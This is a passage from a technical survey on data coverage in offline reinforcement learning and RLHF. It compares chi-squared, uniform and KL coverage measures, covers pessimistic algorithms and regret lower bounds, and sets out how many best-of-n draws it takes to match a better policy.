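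Xie and Jiang also stop measuring coverage one time step at a time, which they consider the larger improvement. In a long chain of states with only one action, there is only one policy. If the data come from that policy, there is no distribution shift and $C_{\text{eff}} = 1$. But the agent is in state $t$ at step $t$ with probability 1, while that state has probability only $(1-\gamma)\gamma^t$ in the data. The ratio at a single step is therefore at least $1/(1-\gamma)$, which is 100 for $\gamma = 0.99$.

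If $\Pi$ contains every policy, using the average density ratio instead of the largest does not lower the worst-case coefficient. For a single prompt, the policy that always gives response $y$ has $C = C_\infty = 1/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$, so the maximum of either coefficient over all policies is one over the probability of the rarest response. The difference between average and largest ratios matters only for a restricted class or a particular comparator.

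Off-policy evaluation estimates the value of a particular policy from data that another policy collected. In a bandit, averaging $w\,r$ over $n$ logged samples gives an unbiased estimate with variance at most $R_{\max}^2\,C/n$. If every reward were 1, the variance would be exactly $\chi^2/n$. Duan, Jia and Wang (2020) found that a chi-squared term also governs the error of evaluation by regression. Their divergence includes only the differences between distributions that the chosen function class can detect, so it can be much smaller than the full $\chi^2$.

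### Pessimism

A bandit with one prompt is enough to show how an algorithm can avoid depending on the data's coverage of every policy. The following example is much like one in *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning* (Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues, 2021). One response has probability 0.9 under the data distribution and always earns a reward of 0.5. Each of 100 other responses has probability 0.001 and earns 1 a quarter of the time and 0 otherwise.

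A greedy learner picks the response with the highest observed average. In 1,000 samples, a rare response typically appears once, and the chance that it appears and earns 1 every time is about 10%. With 100 such responses, at least one almost certainly has a perfect record, so the greedy learner picks one and gets an expected reward of 0.25. With 10,000 samples, some rare response still has an average above 0.5 about 97% of the time. Although the best response has a density ratio of only 1.1, the greedy learner fails because of the rare responses, which have a ratio of 1,000, and it becomes reliable only when there is enough data to judge all of them.

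Pessimism means marking down each estimate by the uncertainty that the data leave about it. If response $y$ appears $N(y)$ times among $N$ samples with average reward $\hat r(y)$, and there are $A$ responses in all, the algorithm of Rashidinejad and colleagues picks the response with the highest value of

$$\hat r(y) - \sqrt{\frac{\log(2A/\delta)}{2N(y)}}.$$

This is a lower confidence bound, a value that the true average exceeds with high probability. They set $\delta = 1/N$, and give a response with no samples an estimate of 0 and a penalty of 1. For 1,000 samples, the example gives these values:

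| Response | True average | Times seen | Observed average | Lower confidence bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common response | 0.5 | 900 | 0.5 | 0.42 |
| Rare response with a lucky draw | 0.25 | 1 | 1 | −1.47 |
| Rare response never seen | 0.25 | 0 | none | −1 |

A rare response would need at least 19 samples, all with reward 1, to overtake the common one. The pessimistic learner therefore has no regret here. It would also miss a rare response whose true average reward was 0.9. Its regret would then be 0.4 relative to a comparator that always gave that response. But this comparator has a coefficient of 1,000, and 1,000 samples provide little information about it.

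The argument works for any policy class. Let $L(\pi)$ be a lower bound on $J(\pi)$ that holds for all policies at once, and let $\hat\pi$ maximize $L$. Then

$$J(\pi^*) - J(\hat\pi) \;\le\; J(\pi^*) - L(\hat\pi) \;\le\; J(\pi^*) - L(\pi^*).$$

The first step holds because the lower bound is valid for $\hat\pi$, and the second holds because $\hat\pi$ maximizes that bound. Only the uncertainty about the comparator remains. If the algorithm overestimates the value of a poorly covered policy, the penalty cancels the overestimate.

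For bandits with a best response $y^*$, Rashidinejad and colleagues define the single-policy coefficient as $C^* = 1/\mu(y^*)$. The expected regret of their pessimistic algorithm is at most of order $\sqrt{C^*\log(NA)/N}$. When $C^* \ge 2$, they prove that no algorithm can guarantee better than order $\sqrt{C^*/N}$, so theirs is optimal up to the logarithmic factor. Greedy selection has no such guarantee, because for any $N \ge 500$ there is a bandit with $C^* \le 1.1$ in which its expected regret is close to 0.3.

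Pessimism is not always the best choice. If $C^* < 2$, the best response makes up more than half of the data, and picking the most frequent response has regret that falls exponentially in $N$. No setting of the penalty in the pessimistic bandit algorithm achieves both this rate and the optimal rate for larger $C^*$. With $S \ge 2$ states this conflict disappears, because pessimism has regret of order $\sqrt{S(C^*-1)/N} + S/N$ up to logarithms, which matches a lower bound. Here $C^*$ is the largest ratio over states. The factor $S$ would be enormous for language models, since each prompt is a state and this analysis does not let the learner generalize across prompts.

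These results do not settle whether the largest or the average ratio is the right measure. The comparator in the bandit always gives the same response, so its $C$ and $C_\infty$ are equal.

Several groups developed pessimistic algorithms at about the same time. Rashidinejad and colleagues note that Jin, Yang and Wang had proposed a similar algorithm without stating how its regret depends on coverage. *Provably Good Batch Reinforcement Learning Without Great Exploration* (2020) slightly modifies policy iteration and Q-iteration to filter out poorly covered state–action pairs, so the algorithms no longer need concentrability for all policies.

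### Pessimistic reward learning from preferences

In RLHF the data are comparisons, so the learner never observes a reward directly. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, study rewards of the form $\theta\cdot\phi(x,y)$, where $\phi$ is a known vector of $d$ features and $\theta$ is unknown. They fit $\theta$ to the labels by maximum likelihood. They then consider all $\theta$ within a confidence region around the fit and choose the policy with the best worst-case reward over that region. Its regret is at most of order

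$$\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}}\;\Big\|\Sigma^{-1/2}\big(\mathbb{E}[\phi(x,\pi^*(x))] - v\big)\Big\|,$$

up to factors that depend on the scale of the rewards and the confidence level. The matrix $\Sigma$ averages the outer products of the feature differences between compared responses, so the norm is large if the comparator's features lie in directions that the comparisons rarely test.

The vector $v$ is included because comparisons reveal only differences in reward. Suppose two responses have features $(1,1)$ and $(1,0)$. Their difference is $(0,1)$, so no number of comparisons will reveal the weight on the first feature, and with $v = 0$ the norm would be unbounded. Setting $v = (1,0)$ removes the shared feature, which has no effect on the choice between the responses. One suggested choice of $v$ is the most common feature vector in the data.

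They also show that the greedy policy for the maximum-likelihood reward can fail when the comparator is well covered. In one bandit with four actions, its expected regret is at least 0.1 for every $n > 1$, while the pessimistic policy's regret falls like $1/\sqrt n$. A lower bound shows that this rate is optimal up to constants when the norm is bounded.

Zhan, Uehara and colleagues (2023), in *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, extend the idea to general reward classes such as neural networks. Their algorithm keeps every reward function whose likelihood is close to the maximum. It then chooses the policy whose advantage over a reference distribution is largest under the least favourable of these functions. If both compared responses come from the base model, which also serves as the reference, the coverage coefficient is

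$$C_r = \sup_{r}\;\frac{\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[g] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[g]}{\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{y,y'\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[(g(y)-g(y'))^2\big]}}, \qquad g = r^* - r,$$

or zero if the supremum is negative. The regret is at most of order $C_r\,\kappa/\sqrt n$, times the square root of the log size of the reward class. The factor $\kappa$ is one over the smallest slope of the preference curve. For Bradley–Terry preferences it grows like $e^{R_{\max}}$, because annotators almost always agree on a pair with a large reward gap and their labels then reveal little about how large the gap is.

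Zhan and colleagues bound $C_r$ by $\sqrt{C_\infty}$. In the setting above, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives a tighter bound, $\sqrt{\chi^2/2}$, which is exact if the reward class is rich enough. For the rare-set example, with a largest ratio of a million and a $\chi^2$ of about 10,000, this reduces the bound from 1,000 to 71. A limited reward class can make $C_r$ smaller still. $C_r$ is zero if the comparator is the base model, so with high probability the algorithm's output is at least as good as the base model.

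Coverage of individual steps is not enough when people compare whole trajectories. Zhan and colleagues construct problems of $H$ steps in which the largest density ratio is $C$ at any single step but $C^H$ for whole trajectories. They prove that a bound on per-step ratios can leave a constant regret however many comparisons there are, even if the true reward is a sum over steps. Annotators who compare complete answers give this kind of feedback, so the relevant density ratio is the one for the complete response.

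These algorithms are hard to use because finding the policy with the best worst case over a set of reward functions is computationally intractable in general. For practical use, Zhan and colleagues suggest a version that replaces the constraint with a penalty term.

### DPO, RLHF and the KL ball

Standard alignment methods use a KL penalty instead of explicit pessimism. In *The Importance of Online Data*, Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024) work out what coverage these methods need. They assume that the learned reward, explicit in RLHF and implicit in DPO, has a root mean squared error of at most $\varepsilon_{\text{RM}}$ on base-model samples. They measure regret in KL-penalized true reward.

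DPO has a proven regret bound of order $C_{\text{glo}}\,\varepsilon_{\text{RM}}$, where $C_{\text{glo}}$ is the largest density ratio of any policy on any response. $C_{\text{glo}}$ is at least the number of possible responses, which is about $10^{470}$ for 100-token responses with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens.

They also show that DPO has no guarantee if the base model gives some response zero probability. Suppose there are three responses and the base model never gives the third. Suppose also that DPO's implicit reward is too low by $\varepsilon$ on each of the other two, an error consistent with the data. Compared with the optimal policy, both of their probabilities then shrink by a factor of $e^{-\varepsilon/\beta}$, and the rest goes to the third response. For $\varepsilon = \beta = 0.1$, the third response receives 63% of the probability, although no annotator has seen it. The KL divergence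 is infinite, and so is the regret. Real language models rarely give a response a probability of exactly zero, so their divergence would be large but finite. The loss of true reward depends on how bad the third response is.

RLHF avoids this failure if the learned reward stays between $-R'$ and $R'$, which developers can ensure by clipping. The trained policy must score at least as well as the base model on the penalized objective, so its KL divergence from the base model is at most $2R'/\beta$. Song and colleagues obtain a regret bound of order $C_{\text{KL}}\,\varepsilon_{\text{RM}}$, where $C_{\text{KL}}$ is the largest density ratio among policies within that KL distance. They describe covering only these policies as partial coverage, and conclude that RLHF needs less data coverage than DPO.

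But a KL ball does not by itself keep density ratios small, as the rare-set example showed. Song and colleagues point out that a policy with divergence $K$ can have a ratio as large as about $e^{K/p}$ on a response it gives probability $p$. The ball may barely restrict the ratio at all. Suppose the base model gives a response probability $q$, and a policy outputs that response with probability $p$ and otherwise samples from the base model. The policy's KL divergence is at most $p\log(1/q)$. If $K = 20$ and $\log(1/q) = 1{,}000$, the policy stays within the ball with $p = 0.02$. Its ratio on the response is then at least $0.02/q$, only 50 times smaller than the largest ratio any policy could have.

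The stronger reason to expect RLHF to do better is that its reward is bounded, while DPO's implicit reward has no comparable bound. The exact maximizer of RLHF's objective has a density ratio proportional to $e^{\hat r/\beta}$, so the ratio is at most $e^{2R'/\beta}$ on every response, however rare. With $R' = 1$ and $\beta = 0.1$, this limit is about 500 million, which is large but doesn't depend on the length of the response.

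Song and colleagues tested a remedy called HyPO, which adds to DPO a KL penalty computed on fresh, unlabelled samples from the policy being trained. On a summarization task with a 2.8-billion-parameter model, it reduced the KL divergence from 69 to 49 nats and raised the GPT-4-judged win rate from 44.4% to 50.5%. PPO still had a higher win rate. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment*, use unlabelled samples in the same way for another alignment method, and state that the KL constraint does not imply coverage, which remains a separate assumption.

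Song and colleagues conjecture that RLHF cannot achieve meaningful regret when the base model covers only the comparator policy, because a KL penalty is too weak to provide pessimism. Huang, Zhan and colleagues added a chi-squared penalty to direct alignment and obtained a single-policy guarantee, which requires coverage of only the comparator.

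## Why squared reward error leads to the chi-squared coefficient

A reward model fitted to base-model responses may be much less accurate on another policy's responses. If we measure its accuracy by squared error, the chi-squared coefficient gives the exact limit on how much worse it can get.

### Carrying the error to another policy

Write $\Delta(y) = \hat r(y) - r^*(y)$ for the error on a response, and let $w$ and $C$ now be the density ratio and chi-squared coefficient of any policy $\pi$. Weighting base-model responses by $w$ gives

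$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}|\Delta| = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[w\,|\Delta|\big].$$

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average of a product is at most the product of the two root mean squares. Hence

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}|\Delta| \;\le\; \sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[w^2]}\,\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[\Delta^2]} \;=\; \sqrt{C}\;\varepsilon_{\text{RM}}.$$

With $C = 100$, for example, the average error under $\pi$ is at most ten times the root mean squared error on base-model samples.

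No better bound is possible from $C$ and $\varepsilon_{\text{RM}}$ alone. Cauchy–Schwarz is an equality when one factor is proportional to the other, so take

$$\Delta(y) = \frac{\varepsilon_{\text{RM}}}{\sqrt C}\,w(y).$$

The mean square of this error under the base model is $\varepsilon_{\text{RM}}^2\,C/C = \varepsilon_{\text{RM}}^2$, as required. Its average under $\pi$ is $\varepsilon_{\text{RM}}\,\mathbb{E}_\pi[w]/\sqrt C = \sqrt C\,\varepsilon_{\text{RM}}$. In the worst case, the reward model overrates each response in proportion to how strongly $\pi$ favours it relative to the base model. Training a policy on $\hat r$ pushes towards this case because it shifts probability towards responses that $\hat r$ overrates.

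The usual training methods control squared error, so it is a natural starting point. Huang, Zhan and colleagues consider the difference in reward between two base-model responses, which is the only reward information in preference labels. If the true reward is among the candidates, the maximum-likelihood fit to $n$ comparisons estimates these differences with a mean squared error of order $1/n$, times a factor that grows exponentially in $R_{\max}$. The same Cauchy–Schwarz step applies when one response comes from $\pi$ and the other from the base model. The resulting bound is proportional to $\sqrt{C/n}$, so quadrupling the number of comparisons halves it.

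An error shared by all responses does no harm, since it cancels when one compares two policies. Subtracting the base model's average error gives

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\Delta] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[\Delta] = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[(w-1)\,\Delta\big] \;\le\; \sqrt{C-1}\;\varepsilon_{\text{RM}},$$

a version that Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026), in *Best-of-Tails*, use in their regret analysis. For large $C$ the change is negligible, but it matters for policies close to the base model. If $\pi$ is the base model restricted to an event of probability 0.88, $\sqrt C$ is 1.07 and $\sqrt{C-1}$ is 0.37.

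Regret involves two such transfers. Suppose that a method's output $\hat\pi$ scores at least as well as the comparator on the learned reward, and let $\hat C$ be the chi-squared coefficient of $\hat\pi$. The true rewards can then favour the comparator only to the extent that $\hat r$ underrates the comparator's responses or overrates those of $\hat\pi$:

$$J(\pi^*) - J(\hat\pi) \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[-\Delta] + \mathbb{E}_{\hat\pi}[\Delta] \;\le\; \big(\sqrt{C} + \sqrt{\hat C}\big)\,\varepsilon_{\text{RM}}.$$

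Greedy methods need coverage of every policy they might output because of the $\hat C$ term. Pessimism can remove this term, but the $C$ term remains because it comes from uncertainty about the comparator's reward.

### The uniform coefficient and KL

The bound from the analysis of fitted Q-iteration has the same form, with the uniform coefficient in place of $C$:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}|\Delta| \;\le\; \sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\Delta^2]} \;\le\; \sqrt{C_\infty}\;\varepsilon_{\text{RM}}.$$

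This bound is never tighter than the chi-squared bound, because $C \le C_\infty$. It controls the root mean square of the error under $\pi$ as well as its average, but regret depends only on averages.

In the rare-set example, the comparator puts probability 0.01 on a set that has probability $10^{-8}$ under the base model. Suppose the learned reward is wrong by 1 on this set and exact everywhere else. Then $\varepsilon_{\text{RM}} = \sqrt{10^{-8}} = 10^{-4}$, and the average error under the comparator is 0.01. The chi-squared bound is $\sqrt{10{,}001}\times 10^{-4}$, which is also 0.01. The uniform bound is $\sqrt{10^6}\times 10^{-4} = 0.1$, which is ten times the average error and equals the root mean squared error under the comparator, $\sqrt{0.01}$.

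KL leads to a different kind of bound. Suppose that rewards lie between 0 and 1, so that no error exceeds 1, and that all we know about $\pi$ is that its KL divergence from the base model is at most $K$. Put an error of 1 on a set of base-model probability $\varepsilon_{\text{RM}}^2$ and no error elsewhere. The mean squared error is then exactly $\varepsilon_{\text{RM}}^2$. Let $\pi$ give this set probability $q$ and otherwise keep the base model's proportions. Its divergence is

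$$\mathrm{KL} = q\log\frac{q}{\varepsilon_{\text{RM}}^2} + (1-q)\log\frac{1-q}{1-\varepsilon_{\text{RM}}^2}.$$

As long as $q \ge \varepsilon_{\text{RM}}^2$, the second term is zero or negative, and the first is at most $q\log(1/\varepsilon_{\text{RM}}^2)$. The policy can therefore afford

$$q = \frac{K}{\log(1/\varepsilon_{\text{RM}}^2)},$$

or $q = 1$ if the formula gives more than 1. Its average error is $q$, so no guarantee based on KL alone can be smaller than this.

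The worst case is not much larger. For any $t > 0$, the variational formula for KL states that

$$t\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi}|\Delta| \;\le\; K + \log \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[e^{t|\Delta|}\big].$$

If the error $|\Delta|$ is at most 1, then $e^{t|\Delta|} \le 1 + t|\Delta| + e^t\Delta^2$. With $t = \log(1/\varepsilon_{\text{RM}}^2)$, the right-hand side averages at most $2 + \varepsilon_{\text{RM}}\log(1/\varepsilon_{\text{RM}}^2)$, which is always below 2.74. The average error under $\pi$ is therefore at most about $(K+1)/\log(1/\varepsilon_{\text{RM}}^2)$.

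A KL guarantee thus improves only logarithmically as the reward model gets better. Best-of-n with 60,000 draws has a divergence of 10 nats. If $\varepsilon_{\text{RM}} = 0.01$, every response from a policy within that budget can be one on which the reward model is wrong by 1. To bring the guarantee down to 0.01, $\varepsilon_{\text{RM}}$ would have to be below $10^{-217}$. Because the squared error is inversely proportional to the number of comparisons, halving the guarantee requires roughly squaring that number.

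For each coefficient of the rare-set comparator, the next table gives the largest average error that a policy with that coefficient could have. The KL entries come from the construction above, with $q$ solved exactly, so any error bound based on KL must be at least as large as these entries.

| Known about the policy | $\varepsilon_{\text{RM}} = 10^{-4}$ | $\varepsilon_{\text{RM}} = 10^{-6}$ | $\varepsilon_{\text{RM}} = 10^{-8}$ |
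|---|---|---|---|
| $C = 10{,}001$ | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.000001 |
| $C_\infty = 10^6$ | 0.1 | 0.001 | 0.00001 |
| KL = 0.128 nats | 0.010 | 0.006 | 0.004 |

At $\varepsilon_{\text{RM}} = 10^{-4}$, KL does as well as the chi-squared coefficient here because the rare-set comparator is the policy used in the construction. When the reward model improves a hundredfold, this comparator's possible error also falls a hundredfold. But another policy with the same KL could put probability 0.006 on a set of base-model probability $10^{-12}$, so KL alone doesn't distinguish the two policies.

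The chi-squared bound can be very loose when the reward model is inaccurate. The worst-case error is proportional to $w$, and it fits within a reward range of 1 only if $\varepsilon_{\text{RM}} \le \sqrt C/C_\infty$. For the rare-set comparator this limit is $10^{-4}$, and realistic reward models are far less accurate. At $\varepsilon_{\text{RM}} = 0.01$, the chi-squared bound is 1, which is no better than the bound the reward range already gives. But the comparator visits the rare set only 1% of the time, so errors there add at most 0.01 to the average. Errors elsewhere add about 0.01 more, so the true maximum is about 0.02. A few enormous ratios can therefore make $C$ far too pessimistic, and a measure that caps their contribution does better.

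### When errors have thin tails

The poor showing of KL depends on errors that are rare and large. Suppose instead that $\Delta$ is normally distributed over base-model samples, with mean zero and standard deviation $\varepsilon_{\text{RM}}$. The average of $e^{t\Delta}$ is then $e^{t^2\varepsilon_{\text{RM}}^2/2}$, and the variational formula with $t = \sqrt{2K}/\varepsilon_{\text{RM}}$ gives

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\Delta] \;\le\; \sqrt{2K}\;\varepsilon_{\text{RM}}.$$

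This is proportional to $\varepsilon_{\text{RM}}$ and always smaller than the chi-squared bound. For the rare-set comparator, it is 0.00005 instead of 0.01. An error of 1 on the rare set would be 10,000 standard deviations from the mean, so the normality assumption excludes it.

Jain, Bhattad and Chowdhury (2026), in *Privacy Without Regret*, find a similar effect for a complete algorithm. They add random noise from a Gumbel distribution to the learned rewards before best-of-n selection, in order to protect the privacy of the people whose preferences trained the reward model. With many draws, this amounts to sampling from the policy that maximizes learned reward minus a KL penalty, where the scale of the noise plays the part of $\beta$. If the errors are normal, their regret bound is of order

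$$\beta\,C + \frac{\varepsilon_{\text{RM}}^2}{\beta} + \sqrt C\,\varepsilon_{\text{RM}},$$

plus a term that vanishes as the number of draws grows. Setting $\beta = \varepsilon_{\text{RM}}/\sqrt C$ makes all three terms equal to $\sqrt C\,\varepsilon_{\text{RM}}$. Without an assumption about the shape of the errors, by contrast, Huang, Block and colleagues note that a KL penalty can miss this rate whatever the value of $\beta$.

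It would be hard to check whether a real reward model's errors are normally distributed as far into the tail as the argument requires. Base-model samples almost never fall in the rare set, so an ordinary test set would look the same with or without the large error there. The chi-squared bound doesn't require this check because it holds for errors of any shape.

### A lower limit on regret for every algorithm

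A better algorithm might conceivably avoid the loss of $\sqrt C\,\varepsilon_{\text{RM}}$ that comes from uncertainty about the comparator. Huang, Block and colleagues prove that none can in the worst case. Fix a prompt, a base model and an algorithm with sample-and-evaluate access. For any $C^*$ from 16 up to the largest chi-squared coefficient that any policy has, there are a true reward, a learned reward with error $\varepsilon_{\text{RM}}$ and a comparator with $C \le C^*$ for which

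$$J(\pi^*) - J(\hat\pi) \;\ge\; \tfrac14\sqrt{C^*\,\varepsilon_{\text{RM}}^2}.$$

The bound does not depend on the number of draws. With more draws, the algorithm learns more about the base model and the learned reward, but in the hard instance neither contains any information about the true reward.

The proof sets the learned reward to zero for every response. The algorithm's output distribution $\hat\pi$ is then the same whatever the true reward is, so one can choose the true reward to suit $\hat\pi$. Let $w$ and $\hat w$ be the density ratios of the comparator and of $\hat\pi$. The most damaging choice is

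$$r^*(y) = \varepsilon_{\text{RM}}\,\frac{w(y) - \hat w(y)}{\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[(w-\hat w)^2]}},$$

which has a mean square of $\varepsilon_{\text{RM}}^2$ under the base model and gives a regret of $\varepsilon_{\text{RM}}\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[(w-\hat w)^2]}$. This is the worst-case error of the Cauchy–Schwarz argument again, with $w - \hat w$ in place of $w$.

What remains is to find a comparator that is far enough from $\hat\pi$. The choice depends on how far the algorithm has moved from the base model:

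- If $\hat C > C^*/8$, the comparator is the base model itself. Then $\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[(w-\hat w)^2] = \hat C - 1$, which is at least $C^*/16$ because $C^* \ge 16$. The algorithm has concentrated on certain responses for no good reason, and they turn out to be bad.
- If $\hat C \le C^*/8$, the comparator gives the rarest response with extra probability $\lambda$ and otherwise samples from the base model. Let $C_{\max}$ be one over the rarest response's base-model probability, and set $\lambda^2 = C^*/(2C_{\max})$. The comparator's coefficient then lies between $C^*/2$ and $C^*$, and $\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[(w-\hat w)^2]$ is at least $C^*/8$. The algorithm has stayed near the base model and missed a response that was worth seeking out.

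The density ratio of this mixture is far from constant, at about $\sqrt{C^*C_{\max}/2}$ on the rarest response and $1-\lambda$ on all others. If $C^* = 20{,}000$ and the rarest response has probability $10^{-8}$, then $\lambda = 0.01$ and the mixture is the rare-set comparator, which has $C = 10{,}001$ and a $C_\infty$ of a million. So this proof does not show that regret of order $\sqrt{C_\infty}\,\varepsilon_{\text{RM}}$ is unavoidable for comparators with a given $C_\infty$.

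The proof's construction can also violate the assumption that rewards lie between 0 and $R_{\max}$. The constructed $r^*$ can be negative, and its magnitude can reach about $\sqrt{C_{\max}}\,\varepsilon_{\text{RM}}$. For long responses $C_{\max}$ is extremely large, so this magnitude stays within $R_{\max}$ only when $\varepsilon_{\text{RM}}$ is extremely small.

A simpler instance fills both gaps. Suppose that the base model's responses fall into $m \ge 2$ equally likely groups and that the learned reward is zero throughout. The true reward is $\sqrt m\,\varepsilon_{\text{RM}}$ on one group and zero on the others, which gives the right mean squared error. These rewards are valid whenever $\sqrt m\,\varepsilon_{\text{RM}} \le R_{\max}$. The comparator is the base model restricted to the good group, so its density ratio is $m$ on every response it gives, and $C = C_\infty = m$. Any algorithm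 gives some group a probability of at most $1/m$, and if that is the good one, its regret is at least

$$\Big(1 - \frac1m\Big)\sqrt{m}\;\varepsilon_{\text{RM}}.$$

With 100 groups and $\varepsilon_{\text{RM}} = 0.05$, the good group has a true reward of 0.5 and the regret is at least 0.495.

The same lower limit therefore holds under uniform coverage. In *Best-of-Majority*, Di, Ji and colleagues (2025) prove this for problems with a unique best response. Their comparator always gives that response, so $C = C_\infty$. An algorithm may submit $k$ answers, and only the best one counts. With rewards between 0 and 1 and $C \ge 2k$, every algorithm has regret of at least order $\sqrt{C\,\varepsilon_{\text{RM}}^2/k}$ on some instance, which is $\sqrt C\,\varepsilon_{\text{RM}}$ when $k = 1$.

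The two coefficients differ when the comparator's ratio varies. Suppose the base model has a hundred million equally likely groups of responses. One group has a true reward of 1 and the rest have 0, while the learned reward is 0 for all of them, so $\varepsilon_{\text{RM}}$ is $10^{-4}$. Suppose also that the comparator produces the good group with probability 0.01 and otherwise samples from the base model. An algorithm cannot tell which group is good, so in the worst case its regret is almost exactly 0.01, which matches $\sqrt C\,\varepsilon_{\text{RM}}$. Using the uniform coefficient instead would give 0.1, but the regret cannot be that large because the comparator's expected reward is 0.01.

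Huang, Block and colleagues also give an algorithm whose regret against any comparator is at most a constant times $\sqrt C\,\varepsilon_{\text{RM}}$ when its penalty is tuned to that comparator. The chi-squared coefficient therefore sets the best worst-case rate when we know only the reward model's squared error. The uniform coefficient gives the same rate only when the comparator's ratio is roughly constant.

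### The choice of squared error

The whole argument starts from measuring reward error by squares under the base model, and another measure would lead to another coefficient. Cauchy–Schwarz is a special case of Hölder's inequality, which Hsu and colleagues use for a more general bound. For $p, q > 1$ with $1/p + 1/q = 1$,

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}|\Delta| \;\le\; \big(\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[w^q]\big)^{1/q}\,\big(\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}|\Delta|^p\big)^{1/p}.$$

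Setting $p = q = 2$ recovers the chi-squared bound. As $p$ falls to 1, the error measure becomes the mean absolute error and the coefficient becomes $C_\infty$. As $p$ tends to infinity, the error measure becomes the largest error on any response and the coefficient tends to 1, because an error bound that holds for every response does not depend on coverage.

The uniform bound of 0.1 was loose because it combined the largest ratio with a squared error. The same coefficient gives an exact result with the mean absolute error, which is $10^{-8}$ on the rare set. Multiplying this by a $C_\infty$ of a million gives 0.01. In practice, choosing $p$ is a compromise, because a small $p$ requires a bound on the largest ratio, which sampling cannot establish, and a very large $p$ requires a bound on the reward model's worst errors, which training on base-model samples does not provide.

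Squared error also counts errors that do no damage. If $\hat r$ is half of $r^*$, it ranks all responses correctly and best-of-n makes no mistakes, but $\varepsilon_{\text{RM}}$ may be large. Sriraman and Block object to squared error for this reason, and regard the chi-squared requirement as a by-product of using squared error. Squared error also treats overrating and underrating alike, although underrating a bad response does not make best-of-n more likely to choose it.

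Huang, Block and colleagues acknowledge that squared error may not be the tightest measure, so their bounds may be conservative. One of their experiments also suggests this. They sampled answers to a GSM8K problem from Gemma 2 2B and scored them with ARMO-RM, the strongest of their four reward models on this test. The highest-scoring answer was correct, so with enough draws best-of-n would always answer this problem correctly, however large the squared error.

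## How many samples it takes to match a better policy

An algorithm that can only return responses drawn from the base model needs more draws the further the comparator is from that model. To reproduce the comparator to within error $\varepsilon$, it needs at most about $C_\infty\log(1/\varepsilon)$ draws given the uniform coefficient, $C/\varepsilon$ given the chi-squared coefficient and $\exp(\mathrm{KL}/\varepsilon)$ given KL. This sampling requirement is separate from the loss due to an inaccurate reward model, and it remains even if the algorithm knows the exact density ratio of every response it draws.

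### Rejection sampling

Rejection sampling, which John von Neumann introduced in 1951, turns samples from one distribution into samples from another. Choose a number $M$ that is at least $C_\infty$. Draw a response $y$ from the base model, accept it with probability $w(y)/M$, and repeat until one is accepted. The probability that a given draw is $y$ and passes this test is

$$\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\cdot\frac{w(y)}{M} = \frac{\pi^*(y)}{M}.$$

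Each draw therefore has a $1/M$ chance of acceptance, and an accepted response has exactly the comparator's distribution.

With only $N$ draws, the algorithm accepts none of them with probability $(1-1/M)^N \le e^{-N/M}$, and it then has to return an arbitrary draw. The usual measure of the resulting error is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. If this distance is at most $\varepsilon$, the expected rewards differ by at most $\varepsilon R_{\max}$. When $M = C_\infty$, $C_\infty\log(1/\varepsilon)$ draws are enough to keep the distance within $\varepsilon$.

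This can be wasteful, because a handful of responses with enormous ratios forces $M$ to be enormous even if the comparator hardly ever gives them. Truncated rejection sampling uses a smaller $M$ and accepts $y$ with probability $\min(w(y)/M, 1)$. The accepted responses then follow the comparator's distribution trimmed to at most $M$ times the base model and rescaled. Trimming removes a total probability of $E_M$, the excess-ratio divergence, and each draw has a $(1-E_M)/M$ chance of acceptance. The distance from the comparator is therefore at most

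$$E_M + \exp\!\left(-\frac{N(1-E_M)}{M}\right).$$

Drawing more samples shrinks the exponential term but does not change $E_M$. Raising $M$ reduces $E_M$ but makes acceptance rarer. Block and Polyanskiy use a slightly cruder version that discards every response with a ratio above $M$, so it loses the whole coverage profile $\mathrm{Cov}_M$ instead of only the excess.

Other ways of choosing among the draws cannot do much better. For any set of responses $A$, the chance that $N$ draws include a member of $A$ is at most $N\pi_{\text{ref}}(A)$. No selection rule can return a member of $A$ more often than that, even if it uses full knowledge of the comparator. Let $A$ be the set of responses with $w > N$. The comparator's probability of $A$ exceeds $N\pi_{\text{ref}}(A)$ by exactly $E_N$, so the distance between the rule's output distribution and the comparator is at least $E_N$.

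These two results nearly determine how many draws are needed to match any particular comparator. Let $M_\varepsilon$ be the smallest threshold at which $E_M \le \varepsilon$. Every selection rule needs at least $M_\varepsilon$ draws for an error of $\varepsilon$, and truncated rejection sampling has an error of at most $2\varepsilon$ after $M_\varepsilon\log(1/\varepsilon)/(1-\varepsilon)$ draws.

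### From a coefficient to a number of draws

Finding $M_\varepsilon$ requires knowing how $E_M$ varies with $M$, whereas theorems about alignment usually assume a bound on a single coefficient. Block and Polyanskiy work out the worst case for any f-divergence $D_f = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[f(w)]$, with $f$ chosen so that $f$ and its derivative $f'$ are both zero at $w = 1$. Up to constants and a factor of $\log(1/\varepsilon)$, the number of draws is

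$$N \approx (f')^{-1}\!\left(\frac{D_f}{\varepsilon}\right),$$

where $(f')^{-1}$ is the inverse function of the derivative. For the measures in this family, the formula gives:

| Measure | $f'(w)$ | Draws, up to constants and logarithms |
|---|---|---|
| KL | $\log w$ | $\exp(\mathrm{KL}/\varepsilon)$ |
| Chi-squared | $2(w-1)$ | $\chi^2/\varepsilon$ |
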